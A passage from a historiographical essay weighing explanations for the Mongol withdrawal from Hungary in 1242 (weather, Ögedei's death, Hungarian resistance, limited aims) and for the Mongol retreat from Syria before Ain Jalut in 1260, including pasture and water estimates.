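Pinke and colleagues answer that Székesfehérvár always had marshes around it. Its founders built it on islands in a wetland to keep armies out, and an engraving published in 1667 still shows water and swamp on every side. In their reply, Büntgen and Di Cosmo object that a seventeenth-century picture cannot show the conditions of spring 1242. They add that if people relied on marshes to stop an army, that supports their own view that marshes hindered the Mongols.

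Nobody disputes that marsh stopped cavalry. But the weather of 1242 can explain the Mongols' failure to take Székesfehérvár only if the marsh there was worse than usual, and Rogerius's account makes sense without that assumption. The town was normally hard to reach. Frost made it possible to walk up to it for a few weeks, and the thaw restored its usual defences. The Mongols destroyed the foreign merchants' settlement, which stood on firm ground at the edge of the swamp, but they could not take the fortified island. They might have succeeded with another week or two of frost, so in that sense the return to normal weather saved the town.

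Trogir is a weaker example still. A channel of seawater separates the town from the mainland, so rain and melting snow had little effect on how hard it was to reach. Büntgen and Di Cosmo do not mention Trogir in their reply. The other two well-known failures of 1242, at the citadel of Esztergom and the monastery of Pannonhalma, were on hills, and the written sources attribute both to the defenders.

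Pinke and colleagues also argue that if floods had made it hard to move around the plain, the destruction would not have been worst there. Büntgen and Di Cosmo reply that this damage dates from the successful campaign of 1241, and that western Hungary suffered less because the Mongols arrived there in the bad conditions of 1242. Their point about dating is convincing. Archaeologists can often date a burned village to the invasion but not to a particular month, so the finds cannot show how wet the plain was in March 1242. Their explanation for the west is less convincing. The Mongols spent only about two months there, and the region had more woodland to hide in and more Hungarian troops. Any of these could have limited the damage.

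Chroniclers give a little evidence of how well the army could move when it left, describing the Mongols going home with wagons full of plunder. Loaded wagons sink into soft ground much sooner than horses do, so at least some of the roads out of Hungary must have been firm enough to carry them. Büntgen and Di Cosmo suggest that the main army went south through Serbia to reach higher and drier land. This is possible, but by their own account the army followed the Danube part of the way, which is an odd route for an army trying to get away from floods.

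### Would a wet spring have hurt the pasture?

According to the environmental hypothesis, wet soil delays growth and cuts the yield of pasture and fields, but Pinke and colleagues think that rain after a drought would have been good for both. Hungary lies at the dry end of what crops and grass can tolerate, and before modern farming, drought caused the losses that affected the whole country. Herders on the plain valued the spring floods. Research on grassland in temperate climates has found that a first flooding raises the yield. Longer flooding still produces plenty of fodder, though water plants replace some of the grasses.

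Pinke and colleagues support this with modern data showing that, between 1921 and 2010, the yields of four major Hungarian crops tended to rise in years with more rain between March and August. Büntgen and Di Cosmo's objection about drainage applies here, and Pinke and colleagues acknowledge that there are no rainfall measurements for 1241–42 to compare with the modern ones. A more important weakness is that most of this rain falls after the end of March and crops are harvested in summer, so the data cannot show whether a horse could find enough to eat in the middle of March.

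The two positions are easier to reconcile than the exchange suggests. Cold water standing on a meadow in early spring can delay the first grass but produce a better crop in May. Büntgen and Di Cosmo's argument requires only the first effect, and Pinke and colleagues have good evidence for the second. If both are right, the Mongols had a few hard weeks and left just before the meadows grew richer pasture than in the dry summer of 1241.

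In their reply, Büntgen and Di Cosmo accept that extra rain may help on a steppe but argue that thirteenth-century Hungary was different because water levels had been rising, villages had moved to higher ground, and there was less dry land to live on and plough. The research that Laszlovszky and colleagues cite supports much of this. Plant remains from the plain indicate a much wetter climate between 1241 and 1301 than in the two centuries before, and later medieval villages stood higher than earlier ones. But these changes took decades, and the ground water that made the plain wet in 1242 was there in 1241 too. This part of the reply therefore explains why Hungary was marshy, but not why the Mongols found it worse in their second year. It also fits poorly with their hypothesis, whose main advantage over Sinor's was that it focused on a single season.

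The Cumans, who returned after the invasion, often settled on the floodplains of the Hungarian plain's big rivers, and Batu chose the marshy lower Volga as the centre of his state. These examples make it unlikely that marsh in itself deterred the Mongols, though they don't show that the spring of 1242 was good for horses.

Yue and colleagues think that drought in the 1230s made the steppe hard and fast to ride on, though they accept that it also reduced the growth of grass. The Mongols still advanced. If they could manage with thin grass and firm ground, then mud was perhaps a more serious problem than poor pasture in 1242, and the argument about pasture yields matters less than both sides assume. The wet-weather hypothesis would then rely on the evidence for slower movement, which consists mainly of the two sieges.

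### The famine of 1242–43

A terrible famine followed the invasion. Some chroniclers thought it killed more people than the Mongols had, and several describe packs of wolves that attacked people and even entered their houses. Büntgen and Di Cosmo suggest that bad weather helped cause the famine, and that the army left partly because it expected a food shortage.

War is enough to explain most of the hunger. By Kiss's count, the people east of the Danube missed at least two sowings and one harvest, and the Mongols took or destroyed the stored seed. The fifteenth-century historian Jan Długosz reports that they also drove off the draught animals, so peasants had to pull the ploughs themselves. Simon of Saint-Quentin, a friar who travelled to the Mongols in Armenia a few years later, wrote that famine always followed in the countries they destroyed. The churchman Kirakos of Gandzak, whom the Mongols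 had captured, described how their herds ate and trampled the crops in Armenia, and his people starved that winter although it was mild.

Laszlovszky and colleagues go further and call the famine a deliberate weapon. The evidence for intent is mixed, because in 1241 the Mongols spared the crops and had peasants harvest them for the army. The army could have caused the famine unintentionally by eating all the food.

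Weather may still have made the famine worse. Kiss thinks that weeks of hard frost could have damaged the winter crops and killed some of the surviving livestock, and that the October frost recorded in Austria may have reached Hungary. Locusts also arrived during the famine or soon after it. She finds it too simple to blame the invasion for all the troubles of these years. In their reply, Büntgen and Di Cosmo cite her later research and compare the famine with that of 1315–17, which another historian has linked to cold and flooding in Hungary. The comparison shows that bad weather could bring hunger to the country. But the famine of the 1310s affected much of Europe at once, while the chroniclers of the 1240s mostly mention hunger in Hungary together with the Mongol attack. Laszlovszky and colleagues sensibly conclude that the famine of the 1240s was basically man-made, though changes in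 the environment could have made it more severe.

The timing of the famine matters more than its causes in explaining why the Mongols left. The harvest of 1242 was due in the summer, and by then the army was already in Bulgaria. A cold, wet summer could have made the Hungarians hungrier, but it would have come too late to drive the Mongols out.

The hypothesis works only if the Mongols were short of food in the spring, or at least expected to be. Büntgen and Di Cosmo see a sign of this in Rogerius, who writes that the prisoners were first given whole sheep and later only the poorer parts. But he places the change after his captors had left Hungary for the east. By then they may have stopped caring about the prisoners, whom he had heard they were planning to kill. The Mongols also lived mainly on their animals and had just taken most of Hungary's, so they could keep eating for some time after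 the peasants had run out of grain.

### Why a bad spring would not have kept them away

Even if wet weather did leave the Hungarian plain marshy and short of grass, that would explain a temporary move better than a withdrawal from Hungary. New grass comes up within weeks, and wet ground dries in summer. Batu took more than a year to get back to the Volga, so he could have turned back once the plain had recovered.

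Büntgen and Di Cosmo suggest that the Mongols learned in the spring of 1242 how vulnerable the plain was to small changes in the weather, and that this is why Batu and his successors did not try again. This long-term claim meets the same objections as Sinor's. It also leaves out later events, since the Mongols kept sending threats to the Hungarian king and invaded in force in 1285. Chroniclers of the second invasion wrote only short accounts, yet they mention disease, bad weather and hunger among the retreating Mongols. The much fuller accounts of 1242 mention nothing of the kind. Critics of the hypothesis consider this omission significant because most of the writers were churchmen who would gladly have credited God with a flood that saved a Christian kingdom.

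No Mongol source gives a reason for the withdrawal either. Hülegü later wrote to the king of France that his army had used up most of the grass in Syria during the campaign of 1260, so Mongol rulers could be quite open about a shortage of pasture. Batu left no such letter. Its absence proves little, but it means the case for Hungary depends on inference rather than direct testimony like Hülegü's.

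The weaker form of the hypothesis remains fairly plausible. A sudden thaw probably saved Székesfehérvár, and a late frost left Qadan short of grass on the way to the coast. Horses that had lived through a hard winter must have been in poor condition by March. These problems would have made the campaign in the west slower and harder than Batu had reason to expect when he crossed the ice. But they are normal for a cavalry army at the end of winter, and the Mongols had usually dealt with them by resting their horses on the spring grass.

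## Ögedei's death, Hungarian resistance and limited aims as causes of the withdrawal

Before historians began to debate the role of pasture, most of them thought that Batu left Hungary because the great khan Ögedei had died. In 1996 Greg Rogers reviewed the debate, sorted its theories into four groups and found serious objections to all of them. Laszlovszky and colleagues still use his grouping. Sinor's argument about pasture was the "geographical" theory, and the wet-weather hypothesis belongs with it. The other three do not depend on land or climate. According to the "political" theory, the army withdrew because of Ögedei's death in December 1241. In the "military weakness" theory, years of resistance from the Volga to the Danube had worn the Mongols down. According to the "gradual conquest" theory, the Mongols had not planned to keep Hungary this time.

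### What the friars heard in Mongolia

The political theory depends mainly on John of Plano Carpini, the pope's envoy to Mongolia in 1245–47, when Ögedei's son Güyük became great khan. Carpini reported that an aunt of Güyük had poisoned Ögedei while the army was in Hungary, and that the army retreated as a result. C. de Bridia, a Polish friar who drew on the same mission, wrote that Batu was in Hungary when he heard of the death and immediately returned to the steppe. Pow objects that both accounts come from one embassy and that no outside source confirms them.

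He suspects that the friars' informants had confused Batu's withdrawal with Güyük's earlier departure. Güyük had fought in the western war and quarrelled with Batu, and at the end of 1240 an imperial order called him home with his troops. A thirteenth-century Russian chronicler has him leave around the time of the siege of Kiev, in December 1240, because he had heard that the great khan was dead, though Ögedei did not die until a year later. By 1246 people could easily have attached the same story to Batu.

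The rumour of poisoning also circulated at the Mongol court. Rashid al-Din writes that some people accused a relative by marriage who had served Ögedei's wine, until a senior commander pointed out that the khan had always drunk to excess. So Carpini probably accurately repeated what he heard, but it was gossip about events four years earlier.

Later writers seem to have known no more about why the Mongols withdrew. Two Persian histories from the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries follow Juvaini's account of the invasion, which stops after the victory at Muhi, and then add contradictory endings. In one, Ögedei orders Batu back to the steppe, while in the other Batu makes the decision himself. Pow thinks the historians probably invented an explanation because they could not find one.

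### Could the news have arrived in time?

Ögedei died on 11 December 1241, and according to Thomas of Split, the Mongols left Dalmatia by the end of March 1242. If news of his death prompted the withdrawal, it had at most 110 days to reach them. Karakorum, the Mongol capital, is about 6,000 km from the Danube in a straight line, so the news would have had to travel about 55 km a day, or 73 km a day if the road was a third longer.

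A horse relay could easily do better on good roads. Marco Polo claimed that Kublai's express riders covered 250 miles (400 km) a day by changing horses every 25 miles, but he was describing China decades later, where a large population could staff and supply the stations. Pow therefore compares recorded journeys on the routes to the west.

| Journey | Traveller or source | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Volga to Mongolia | Carpini, April to July 1246 | 105 |
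| Mongolia to the Volga | Carpini, November 1246 to May 1247 | 173 |
| Volga to Mongolia | William of Rubruck, a friar, September to December 1253 | 103 |
| Mongolia to the Volga | Rubruck, summer 1254 | about 70 |
| Don to the Danube | Rubruck's estimate for fast riding | about 60 |
| Karakorum to the Syr Darya river (Central Asia) | Chang De, an envoy, February to March 1259 | 44 |
| Syr Darya to the Danube | al-Umari, a Syrian historian | about 120 |

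Pow combines Rubruck's figures to get about 174 days from Karakorum to the Danube, and those of Chang De and al-Umari to get about 164. He concludes that news of Ögedei's death could hardly have arrived in 110 days.

But these travellers are a poor guide to the speed of a message, because an envoy making the whole journey has to rest, while a relay passes the message to a fresh rider. Pow accepts that al-Umari's informants were probably merchants with goods to carry. Even Rubruck averaged about 57 km a day on his summer journey back to the Volga, a straight-line distance of roughly 4,000 km, and that is close to the pace the news needed. Riders could not have used his northern route in January, because it had enough grass only in summer, but his journey shows that the required speed was not extraordinary.

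The poor state of the post relay is a better reason for doubt. Probably late in Ögedei's reign, he and his brother Chaghadai were still planning to connect their post stations with Batu's. C. de Bridia says that advancing armies left men behind to run makeshift stations, so there was probably some chain of posts behind Batu. But gaps between stations tired the horses and delayed riders. Carpini often had to sleep in the snow on his way home in the winter of 1246–47, and Rubruck sometimes rode for three days without finding a station.

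The full 110 days were probably not available either. Ögedei's widow Töregene won power only after a struggle with another of his wives, and she had reason to keep the news from Batu, the enemy of her son Güyük. Batu then needed time to decide and to recall Qadan from the coast. If the message left two weeks late and Batu took two weeks to act on it, the riders had 82 days. On the longer road they would have needed to cover 98 km a day through an Asian winter. A relay might have managed that if almost nothing went wrong.

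Rashid al-Din provides more direct evidence, writing that Batu's forces had not heard of Ögedei's death when they turned back from Hungary to the steppe. Pow traces this passage to a Mongolian original. Rashid al-Din wrote some sixty years later, but he had access to Mongol records and no obvious reason to invent this detail, so Batu probably began to leave before he knew of the death.

### Could the succession have mattered anyway?

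Sinor had also objected in 1972 that if Batu left to help elect a new khan, he should have gone to Mongolia, and he never did. In 1243 Batu told Sübe'etei that he did not want to attend the *quriltai*, the assembly that would choose the khan, and used an illness as his excuse.

Haw (2013), in *The deaths of two Khaghans*, answers that Batu could have withdrawn because of the succession without wanting to attend the election. By returning to his own lands he could influence the outcome, and by staying away from the assembly he could delay a decision in favour of Güyük. Haw compares this with 1260, when the Mongols broke off an invasion of southern China after Möngke's death.

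This answers Sinor's objection but does not solve the problem of timing. Pow adds that a khan's death did not stop Mongol armies everywhere. They attacked the Song in 1242 and 1245, defeated the Seljuk sultan of Anatolia in 1243 and entered Syria in 1244. These campaigns rule out a general duty to stop fighting. They are weaker evidence about Batu, because the commanders in Anatolia and Syria were generals with no claim to the throne, while Batu was the senior prince of the dynasty and his enemy was a leading candidate to become khan.

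A weaker version of the political theory does not require news of Ögedei's death to have reached Batu before he withdrew. Ögedei had been seriously ill in his last years, and Güyük was already on his way home when Batu invaded Hungary. If Batu knew of the khan's illness, he could have expected a succession dispute and been reluctant to begin another year of war far from his own lands. This is plausible, but no contemporary source attributes this reasoning to him. His slow return through the Balkans suggests that he wasn't in a hurry.

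The succession more easily explains why the Mongols did not soon return than why they withdrew. Töregene ruled until 1246, and Batu and Güyük then came close to civil war before Güyük died in 1248. A prince who might have to fight the great khan could not safely send his best troops to the Danube.

### The Danube and the troops behind it

Laszlovszky and colleagues give more weight to Hungarian resistance. Béla later told the pope that the line of the Danube had held the Mongols back for ten months. The river was an obstacle because soldiers were defending it. It would not have stopped the Mongols on its own, since they had crossed larger rivers, although in Russia they had preferred to wait for ice.

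Some of these soldiers had missed the battle of Muhi. Count Ladislaus of Somogy was on his way to join the king when he heard of the defeat and fled with his own men and the bishop of Pécs's troops. The bishop of Oradea had crossed the Danube with his men before the battle. Almost immediately after the withdrawal, Béla fought the duke of Austria to recover his western territories, which would be surprising if the Mongols had destroyed his whole army.

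People on the Great Hungarian Plain resisted too. Rogerius describes how the inhabitants of seventy villages gathered at Pereg, which the Mongols took after a week by filling in its moat. The Mongols also besieged at least five strongholds between Oradea and Cenad, in the east of the kingdom: the two bishops' towns, a settlement at Tămaşda, an island in the Körös river and the abbey of Igriş. Archaeologists have recently found huge ditches around several village churches on the plain. All of these defended villages seem to have fallen, so their resistance delayed the Mongols but did not stop them.

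Rogerius names only Esztergom, Székesfehérvár and Pannonhalma as places in Transdanubia that the Mongols had not taken when they left. But on 2 February 1242, Hungarian defenders from many castles, monasteries and towns wrote to the pope that they were confident they could drive the Mongols back.

Rogerius and the defenders may both be right, because the letter dates from the beginning of the attack and some of the places could have fallen later. Laszlovszky and colleagues think that historians have relied too much on Rogerius, who readily reported even minor Hungarian defeats. They prefer to compare his account with royal charters, which mention local victories and people who crossed the Danube to help their countrymen. But Béla often used charters to commemorate heroic service, so they would rarely mention a failed defence.

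### Did the Mongols fear the Hungarians?

Evidence from the Mongol side supports Latin accounts of Hungarian resistance. According to the *Yuan shi*, the official Chinese history of the Mongol dynasty, the Mongol princes feared the Hungarian army at Muhi and wanted to leave the country during the battle. Carpini also reports that the Mongols tried to flee and that their leaders barely prevented it. Pow argues from such agreement between sources that Latin descriptions of the campaign as hard for the Mongols were not just wishful thinking.

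Carpini seems more reliable on Muhi than on Ögedei's death, because a source based on Mongol records supports his account of the battle, while Rashid al-Din contradicts him on the news of the death. But the passage in the *Yuan shi* describes April 1241, and the princes stayed, won the battle and occupied half the kingdom for almost a year. Their fear at Muhi shows that the victory was close and probably came with heavy losses, but it can explain the withdrawal only if something revived it in 1242. Laszlovszky and colleagues note that the two biographies of Sübe'etei in the same history also record that the Mongols defeated Hungary and captured its city before they left.

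Yurasov (2026), in *Changing Objectives of Batu's Campaign in Hungary*, argues that the Mongol army was gradually running out of military strength and that Ögedei's death gave Batu a pretext for going home. The exhaustion argument is reasonable for an army in its sixth year of war, particularly since Güyük had taken his troops home before the invasion. The pretext argument has the same timing problem as the political theory. If Batu had not heard the news when he turned back, he could only have used it later to justify the decision.

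### Why walls might have been enough

Pow argued in his master's thesis, *Deep ditches and well-built walls* (2012), that European fortifications posed a strategic problem the Mongols could not solve. In his later dissertation, he treats the fortifications as one of several causes of the withdrawal.

The obvious objection to Hungarian resistance as a cause of the withdrawal is that the Mongols were good at sieges. They had captured Kiev a few months before they entered Hungary, and Kaifeng, the capital of the Jin dynasty of northern China, several years earlier, so it seems odd that a Hungarian monastery could hold out against them.

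One possible explanation is that many small strongholds can take longer to conquer than one great city, because each needs its own siege. If an army had to take thirty places like Pereg, at a week each, a single siege force would need about seven months. Three forces could do it in ten weeks, but each would need engineers, fodder and protection from a relief army. Each siege would also use up the grass around it, just when the horses were weakest after the winter. In this explanation, fortifications and local shortages of grass together slowed the army, even if the country as a whole had plenty of grass.

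However, the Mongols spent only about two months in Transdanubia, which is too short to show that they could not have taken Esztergom or Pannonhalma. Elsewhere they kept sieges going for years, and the whole summer of 1242 lay ahead. The surviving strongholds made further conquest slow and difficult, but Batu must also have decided that continuing was not worth the time.

The failure to capture Béla may have influenced the decision to withdraw as much as the failed sieges did. Without him, nobody could surrender the kingdom to the Mongols. Qadan could not reach him at Trogir and took no major stronghold in Dalmatia. Laszlovszky and colleagues suggest that the commanders saw these problems accumulating and thought it best to leave for the time being. They also mention a possible coordinated attack by other hostile powers in the region.

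### Had the Mongols planned to stay?

Batu's decision to withdraw would be easier to understand if he had never planned to hold Hungary. One suggestion is that he came mainly to punish Béla for sheltering the Cumans, whom the Mongols were trying to subdue. A letter that Friar Julian brought back from Russia before the invasion is good evidence that this motive mattered. In it, the Mongol ruler called the Cumans his slaves, ordered Béla not to keep them, and warned that people in tents might escape but that Béla, with his houses and fortresses, could not.

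The American historian Thomas Allsen went further, noting that Chinese and Mongolian sources call the war the "Cuman campaign". He thought its main purpose was to break Cuman power and make the steppe north of the Black Sea the empire's western frontier. Yurasov replies that the Chinese chroniclers were too far away to understand the situation in eastern Europe, but this does not fully answer Allsen, because the Mongol court knew what it had sent its armies to do. Still, the name referred to the whole western war and may not cover every Mongol aim in Hungary. The letter to Béla also demanded his submission, and Julian heard that the Mongols intended to go on to Rome and beyond.

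The historian Timothy May has applied his idea of a "tsunami strategy", a huge invasion followed by a small garrison, to Hungary. In his view, the Mongols conquered countries through a series of invasions, so leaving in 1242 did not mean giving up on conquering Hungary. Sinor likewise argued that Mongol generals followed a timetable, and that contemporaries and historians often mistook their planned withdrawals for defeats.

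May's theory does not easily explain why the Mongols left no garrison in Hungary, not even on the eastern plain. It works better if they meant to keep the steppe and the Russian principalities, with Hungary as the devastated country beyond the new frontier. Batu did consolidate his rule over that eastern territory after 1242. But the Mongols did not invade Hungary in force again until 1285, a very long gap between the waves of a single plan.

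The administration that Rogerius saw seems to show that the Mongols intended to stay, although an army wintering in Hungary would have needed officials even for a temporary occupation. Carpini's report that the Mongols had come prepared to fight for thirty years is harder to reconcile with a short expedition, as are the demands for surrender that they kept sending to European rulers.

Yurasov argues that the Mongols' aims changed during the war. He thinks the invasion began with reconnaissance by advance detachments and became a destructive campaign to prepare Hungary for annexation. When annexation proved impossible, in the winter of 1241–42, the Mongols turned to plunder and tried to capture Béla to force him to pay tribute. The precise stages are hard to prove, but the general idea fits the evidence fairly well. Batu's aims in March 1242 may have been limited because his earlier, larger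 ones had failed.

### Castles and the invasion of 1285

Béla expected the Mongols to return and encouraged his nobles to build castles. The historian Erik Fügedi counted between 147 and 172 new castles from 1242 to 1300, and 22 towns that received privileges in the first three decades of that period. The new hilltop town of Buda was fortified and hard for a cavalry army to approach. The Cumans whom Béla had settled on the plain also gave the kingdom a strong cavalry force.

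Most of the new castles stood near the western and northern borders, facing Austria and Bohemia, although any new Mongol invasion would come from the east. Laszlovszky and colleagues explain that the west had kept more of its people and wealth, so its lords could afford to build. The invasion had also shown which kinds of sites were defensible, and the open plain had few of them. Many builders were probably thinking about their Christian neighbours as well. The castle boom therefore shows that Hungarians valued strong walls after 1242, but it is not direct evidence that walls had made Batu leave.

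When the Mongols returned in 1285, they met much more effective resistance, which Laszlovszky and colleagues attribute to lessons from the earlier invasion. Rashid al-Din described the king of Hungary as the commander of an "innumerable army". Hungary remained independent, although Rashid al-Din also claimed that the Mongol general Noqai had conquered it after repeated attacks.

The 1285 invasion was not a simple test of the new castles, because most of them were far from the eastern frontier and the retreating Mongols also suffered from hunger, disease and bad weather. Hungary was better prepared than in 1241, but it probably also faced a weaker enemy. Princes from all the main branches of Chinggis's family had taken part in the western war that led to the invasion of 1241, while Noqai served the Golden Horde, the separate Mongol state on the western steppe that Batu's successors ruled.

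### Which explanations fit together?

Hungarian resistance and limited aims could both explain the withdrawal if the Mongols reduced their aims because the war was going badly. A hard winter could also have contributed, since tired horses would have made another round of sieges less attractive. Concern about Ögedei's health could have made Batu still less willing to spend a second year in Hungary. A combination of these causes seems more likely than any single one, and it does not require news of Ögedei's death to have reached Batu before he withdrew.

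Some versions of these explanations contradict each other. If Batu always intended to leave in the spring of 1242, then neither the strongholds nor the weather forced him out. If he left because he had heard of Ögedei's death, Rashid al-Din must be wrong about when the news arrived. The table lists the kinds of evidence that could distinguish between the explanations.

| Proposed main cause | Evidence that would support it |
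|---|---|
| News of Ögedei's death | A dated report that reached Batu before he ordered the withdrawal |
| Fear of a coming succession dispute | A message about Ögedei's illness, followed by preparations to leave |
| Hungarian resistance | A Mongol account that connects the order to leave with failed sieges or heavy losses |
| Limited aims from the start | Orders from before the invasion that set a date for leaving or ruled out a garrison |
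| Poor grazing | A Mongol complaint about grass in Hungary, or reports of horses dying there in early 1242 |

Knowing when Batu ordered the withdrawal would be especially useful in explaining it. If he gave the order before his army crossed the Danube, the campaign in Transdanubia was a final raid, and the strongholds that survived there could not have caused the withdrawal. If he gave it in March, after the failures at Esztergom and Székesfehérvár and the unsuccessful hunt for Béla, the case for Hungarian resistance as a cause would be much stronger.

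## Summer pasture and water in Syria, and the defeat at Ain Jalut

Batu left no explanation of his withdrawal from Hungary, but his cousin Hülegü wrote that he took most of his army out of Syria in the spring of 1260 because his troops had used up the pasture. That September, at Ain Jalut in Palestine, the Mamluks destroyed the small force he had left behind. The Mamluks were slave-soldiers who had ruled Egypt since 1250, and the victory gave them Syria as well. A shortage of grass and water may explain why the Mongol force was so small, but it does not explain how the Mamluks won.

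### From Aleppo to Ain Jalut

After capturing Baghdad, Hülegü kept his main army in Azerbaijan, in north-western Iran, for more than a year. He set out again in September 1259 and crossed the Euphrates around the turn of the year. Di Cosmo and colleagues estimate that he had about 60,000 Mongol soldiers, some 300,000 horses, and several thousand Armenian, Georgian and other auxiliaries. Aleppo fell on 25 January 1260 after a week's siege. Al-Nasir Yusuf, the ruler of Syria, fled his camp near Damascus when he heard the news, and Damascus surrendered in February.

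In March or April Hülegü went back to Iran with most of the army, leaving his general Ketbuqa in Syria. Ketbuqa had 10,000 to 20,000 men by most estimates, though Reuven Amitai-Preiss, in *Mongols and Mamluks* (1995), puts the number at 10,000 to 12,000. They were soon spread over a large area. Raiders had ridden as far as Gaza, and an advance guard stayed there to watch Egypt. Ketbuqa put down what was probably a rebellion by the garrison of Damascus, forced the citadel of Baalbek to surrender, and then took castles in the Golan and east of the Jordan.

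Qutuz, the Mamluk sultan, spent the summer raising an army that included many soldiers who had fled from Syria. He marched into Palestine, where the crusaders of Acre gave him supplies. Ketbuqa hurriedly gathered his units from around Damascus and met him on 3 September at Ain Jalut, a place with good water and grass near the Jezreel Valley. The Mongols attacked first. By the end of a day of hard fighting, Ketbuqa was dead and his army was fleeing.

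Amitai-Preiss estimates that 10,000 to 12,000 Mongols fought a similar number of soldiers from Egypt, who also had Syrian and other auxiliaries. Older histories gave the Mamluks 120,000 men against 10,000 Mongols, but Smith traces the 120,000 to a mistranslation of 12,000. In his 1998 review of Amitai-Preiss's book, Smith suggested only 5,000 to 7,000 Mongols, because a tumen could rarely put all its men in the field. Either way, Hülegü's full army would have greatly outnumbered the Mamluks. According to the Syriac chronicler Bar Hebraeus, Qutuz persuaded reluctant officers to join him before the battle by telling them how few Mongols were left in Syria.

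### Hülegü's letter to the king of France

Hülegü gave his explanation in a Latin letter to Louis IX, sent from Maragha in Azerbaijan on 10 April 1262. The letter proposed a military alliance against the Mamluks. Borbone, in *Syro-Mongolian greetings for the King of France*, thinks that Hülegü's Latin notary and interpreter, Richard, most probably wrote it.

Historians have questioned how far such letters reflect what the Mongol rulers wanted to say. Aigle (2005), in *The Letters of Eljigidei, Hülegü, and Abaqa*, emphasises the role of Eastern Christians, who translated the letters and hoped for an alliance with the Latin West. These translators might well have exaggerated Hülegü's friendliness to Christianity, but they had less reason to invent a shortage of grass.

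Hülegü's motives are a bigger problem. He was writing two years after he left Syria, to a king whose help he wanted, and his garrison there had since been defeated. Exhausted pasture was a more dignified reason for leaving than misjudging the enemy or fearing another Mongol ruler. But an absurd excuse would have been risky, because Louis could have asked the crusaders on the Syrian coast, who had watched the campaign.

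An episode from 1277 suggests that the problem was real. After the Mamluks beat a Mongol force in Anatolia, Hülegü's son Abaqa brought an army there that summer but did not go on to Syria. The chronicler Ibn Bibi says this was because of the season, while another chronicler, Ibn Shaddad, says that most of Abaqa's horses had died.

### Grass and water for 300,000 horses

In the 1980s two historians independently argued that Syria could not feed a large Mongol army for long. David Morgan (1985) relied on medieval writers who mention the Mongols' difficulty feeding their horses there. Smith (1984), in *Ayn Jalut*, worked out what the animals needed and compared it with the country's resources. He thought the usual explanations, the struggle over Möngke's succession and the hostility of the Golden Horde, were "inaccurate or inadequate".

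By Smith's figures for grass, 300,000 ponies ate the yearly growth of about eight square miles of good pasture every day, or about 740 square miles in three months. They also needed 1.5 million US gallons (5.7 million litres) of water a day. In winter, fresh grass supplied part of this water and rain filled the rivers, but almost no rain fell from about April to November.

Smith revised his estimates for rivers in 1998 and applied them to a slightly larger herd, the 325,000 ponies that Ghazan took to Syria in 1299. The ponies needed about 1.6 million gallons of water a day.

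| River | Rainy-season peak (million gallons a day) | Yearly average | Dry season | Ponies the dry-season flow could water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quwaiq, at Aleppo | 167 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 180,000 |
| Orontes, at Homs | 89 | 7.1 | 3.6 | 720,000 |
| Barada and Awaj, at Damascus | 8.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 220,000 |

The last column is based on Smith's minimum of five gallons per pony. He had a dry-season figure only for Damascus, where the flow falls to half its average, and assumed that the other rivers also fell by half. By these figures, only the Orontes could have watered the whole herd through the summer.

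He then estimated that the steppe within reach of the river near Homs and Hama, about 1,600 square miles, could feed 325,000 ponies for about six months if it yielded as much as good Inner Asian pasture. An army that arrived in December would have had to split up or leave by the end of June, when the grass would be gone and the autumn rains still months away. Aleppo and Damascus, the obvious places to send the two halves, are 200 miles apart, or two weeks' march.

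But the river figures look much too low. The average for the Barada and the Awaj is less than 100 litres a second, the flow of a small stream, yet these two rivers irrigated the oasis around Damascus. The average for the Orontes is about 310 litres a second, which is very low for one of Syria's main rivers. Smith may have converted the units incorrectly. If the real flows were even three times as large, each river could have watered the entire herd in summer.

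So the volume of water was probably not the limit. Distance from water was a more serious limit, because ponies can only use grass that they can reach between drinks. In winter they could spread over steppe that had rain pools and fresh grass, but in summer they had to stay near the rivers, where they would soon have eaten all the grass. The error doesn't affect Smith's estimate for the grass along the Orontes, which doesn't depend on how much water the river carried.

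### Amitai-Preiss's reply

Amitai-Preiss accepts that the Mongols had these difficulties but thinks Smith and Morgan exaggerated them. He starts with the number of horses. Five horses per man seems right to him for the Mongols, but he thinks their allies probably brought one each and may have made up over a third of the army that invaded Syria in 1281. If a third of an army of 60,000 had one horse per man, the total falls from 300,000 horses to 220,000.

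He also thinks there was more to eat. The Mongols could seize grain, as when the people of Aleppo fled in 1281 and left full granaries. They could graze their horses on the crops and take over the pastures of Syria's own nomads. They did not make full use of the grazing in what are now Israel, Lebanon and Jordan in any of their campaigns. They usually arrived in winter, when water was no problem.

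Smith largely concedes that Syria had enough pasture in total. In 1949 the country had livestock equivalent to eight million sheep, most of it on pasture. Ghazan's 325,000 ponies were equivalent to 1.6 million sheep, or a fifth of that. But Smith argues that the Mongols could not use all of Syria's grass and still keep the army together in case the Mamluks attacked. This seems right, and it makes the dispute narrower than it first appears, since Syria could feed the horses if they spread out.

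Amitai-Preiss also points out that large numbers of Turkmens, nomads who kept animals much as the Mongols did, settled in northern Syria with their herds in this period. Smith replies that they played little part in the Mamluks' wars, although one source counts 40,000 households, enough to supply more warriors than the whole Mamluk army had. He infers that they could not keep enough horses in Syria. But families that settled down with sheep may have had other reasons for not fighting, and the Mamluks may not have trusted them with a larger role.

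The other argument is that the Mongols invaded again in 1281, 1299, 1300 and 1303, which would be hard to understand if they knew that Syria could not support them. Smith thinks they hoped to destroy the Mamluk army in one winter, after which a small force could hold the country. That plan is reasonable for an army that knows it has to leave in spring, so the repeated invasions are weak evidence for either side.

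### How large a garrison could have stayed?

It is harder for Smith to explain why Hülegü left so few men. Smith's 1,600 square miles along the Orontes could feed 325,000 ponies for half a year, or about 160,000 all year. The smaller number is enough for 32,000 men with five ponies each, roughly three times Ketbuqa's force.

The invading army had already grazed there. If all 300,000 horses had spent three months in this one area, they would have eaten nearly half of a year's growth. The rest would have fed about 87,000 ponies for a year, enough for an army of 17,000 men. Trampling and local flocks would lower that figure, while crops, seized grain and pastures elsewhere in Syria would raise it. So Hülegü could almost certainly have left 20,000 men if he had thought he needed them, and probably more if they used several districts.

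Di Cosmo and colleagues disagree. They think the horses left with Ketbuqa were probably the most the region could support, and that their number set the maximum strength of the Mongol defence. Their main comparison is with 1983, when Syria bred an estimated 50,000 horses. But Syria had tractors and lorries by then, so the number of horses depended on demand rather than pasture. Smith's livestock count for 1949 is a much better guide and implies a far higher limit.

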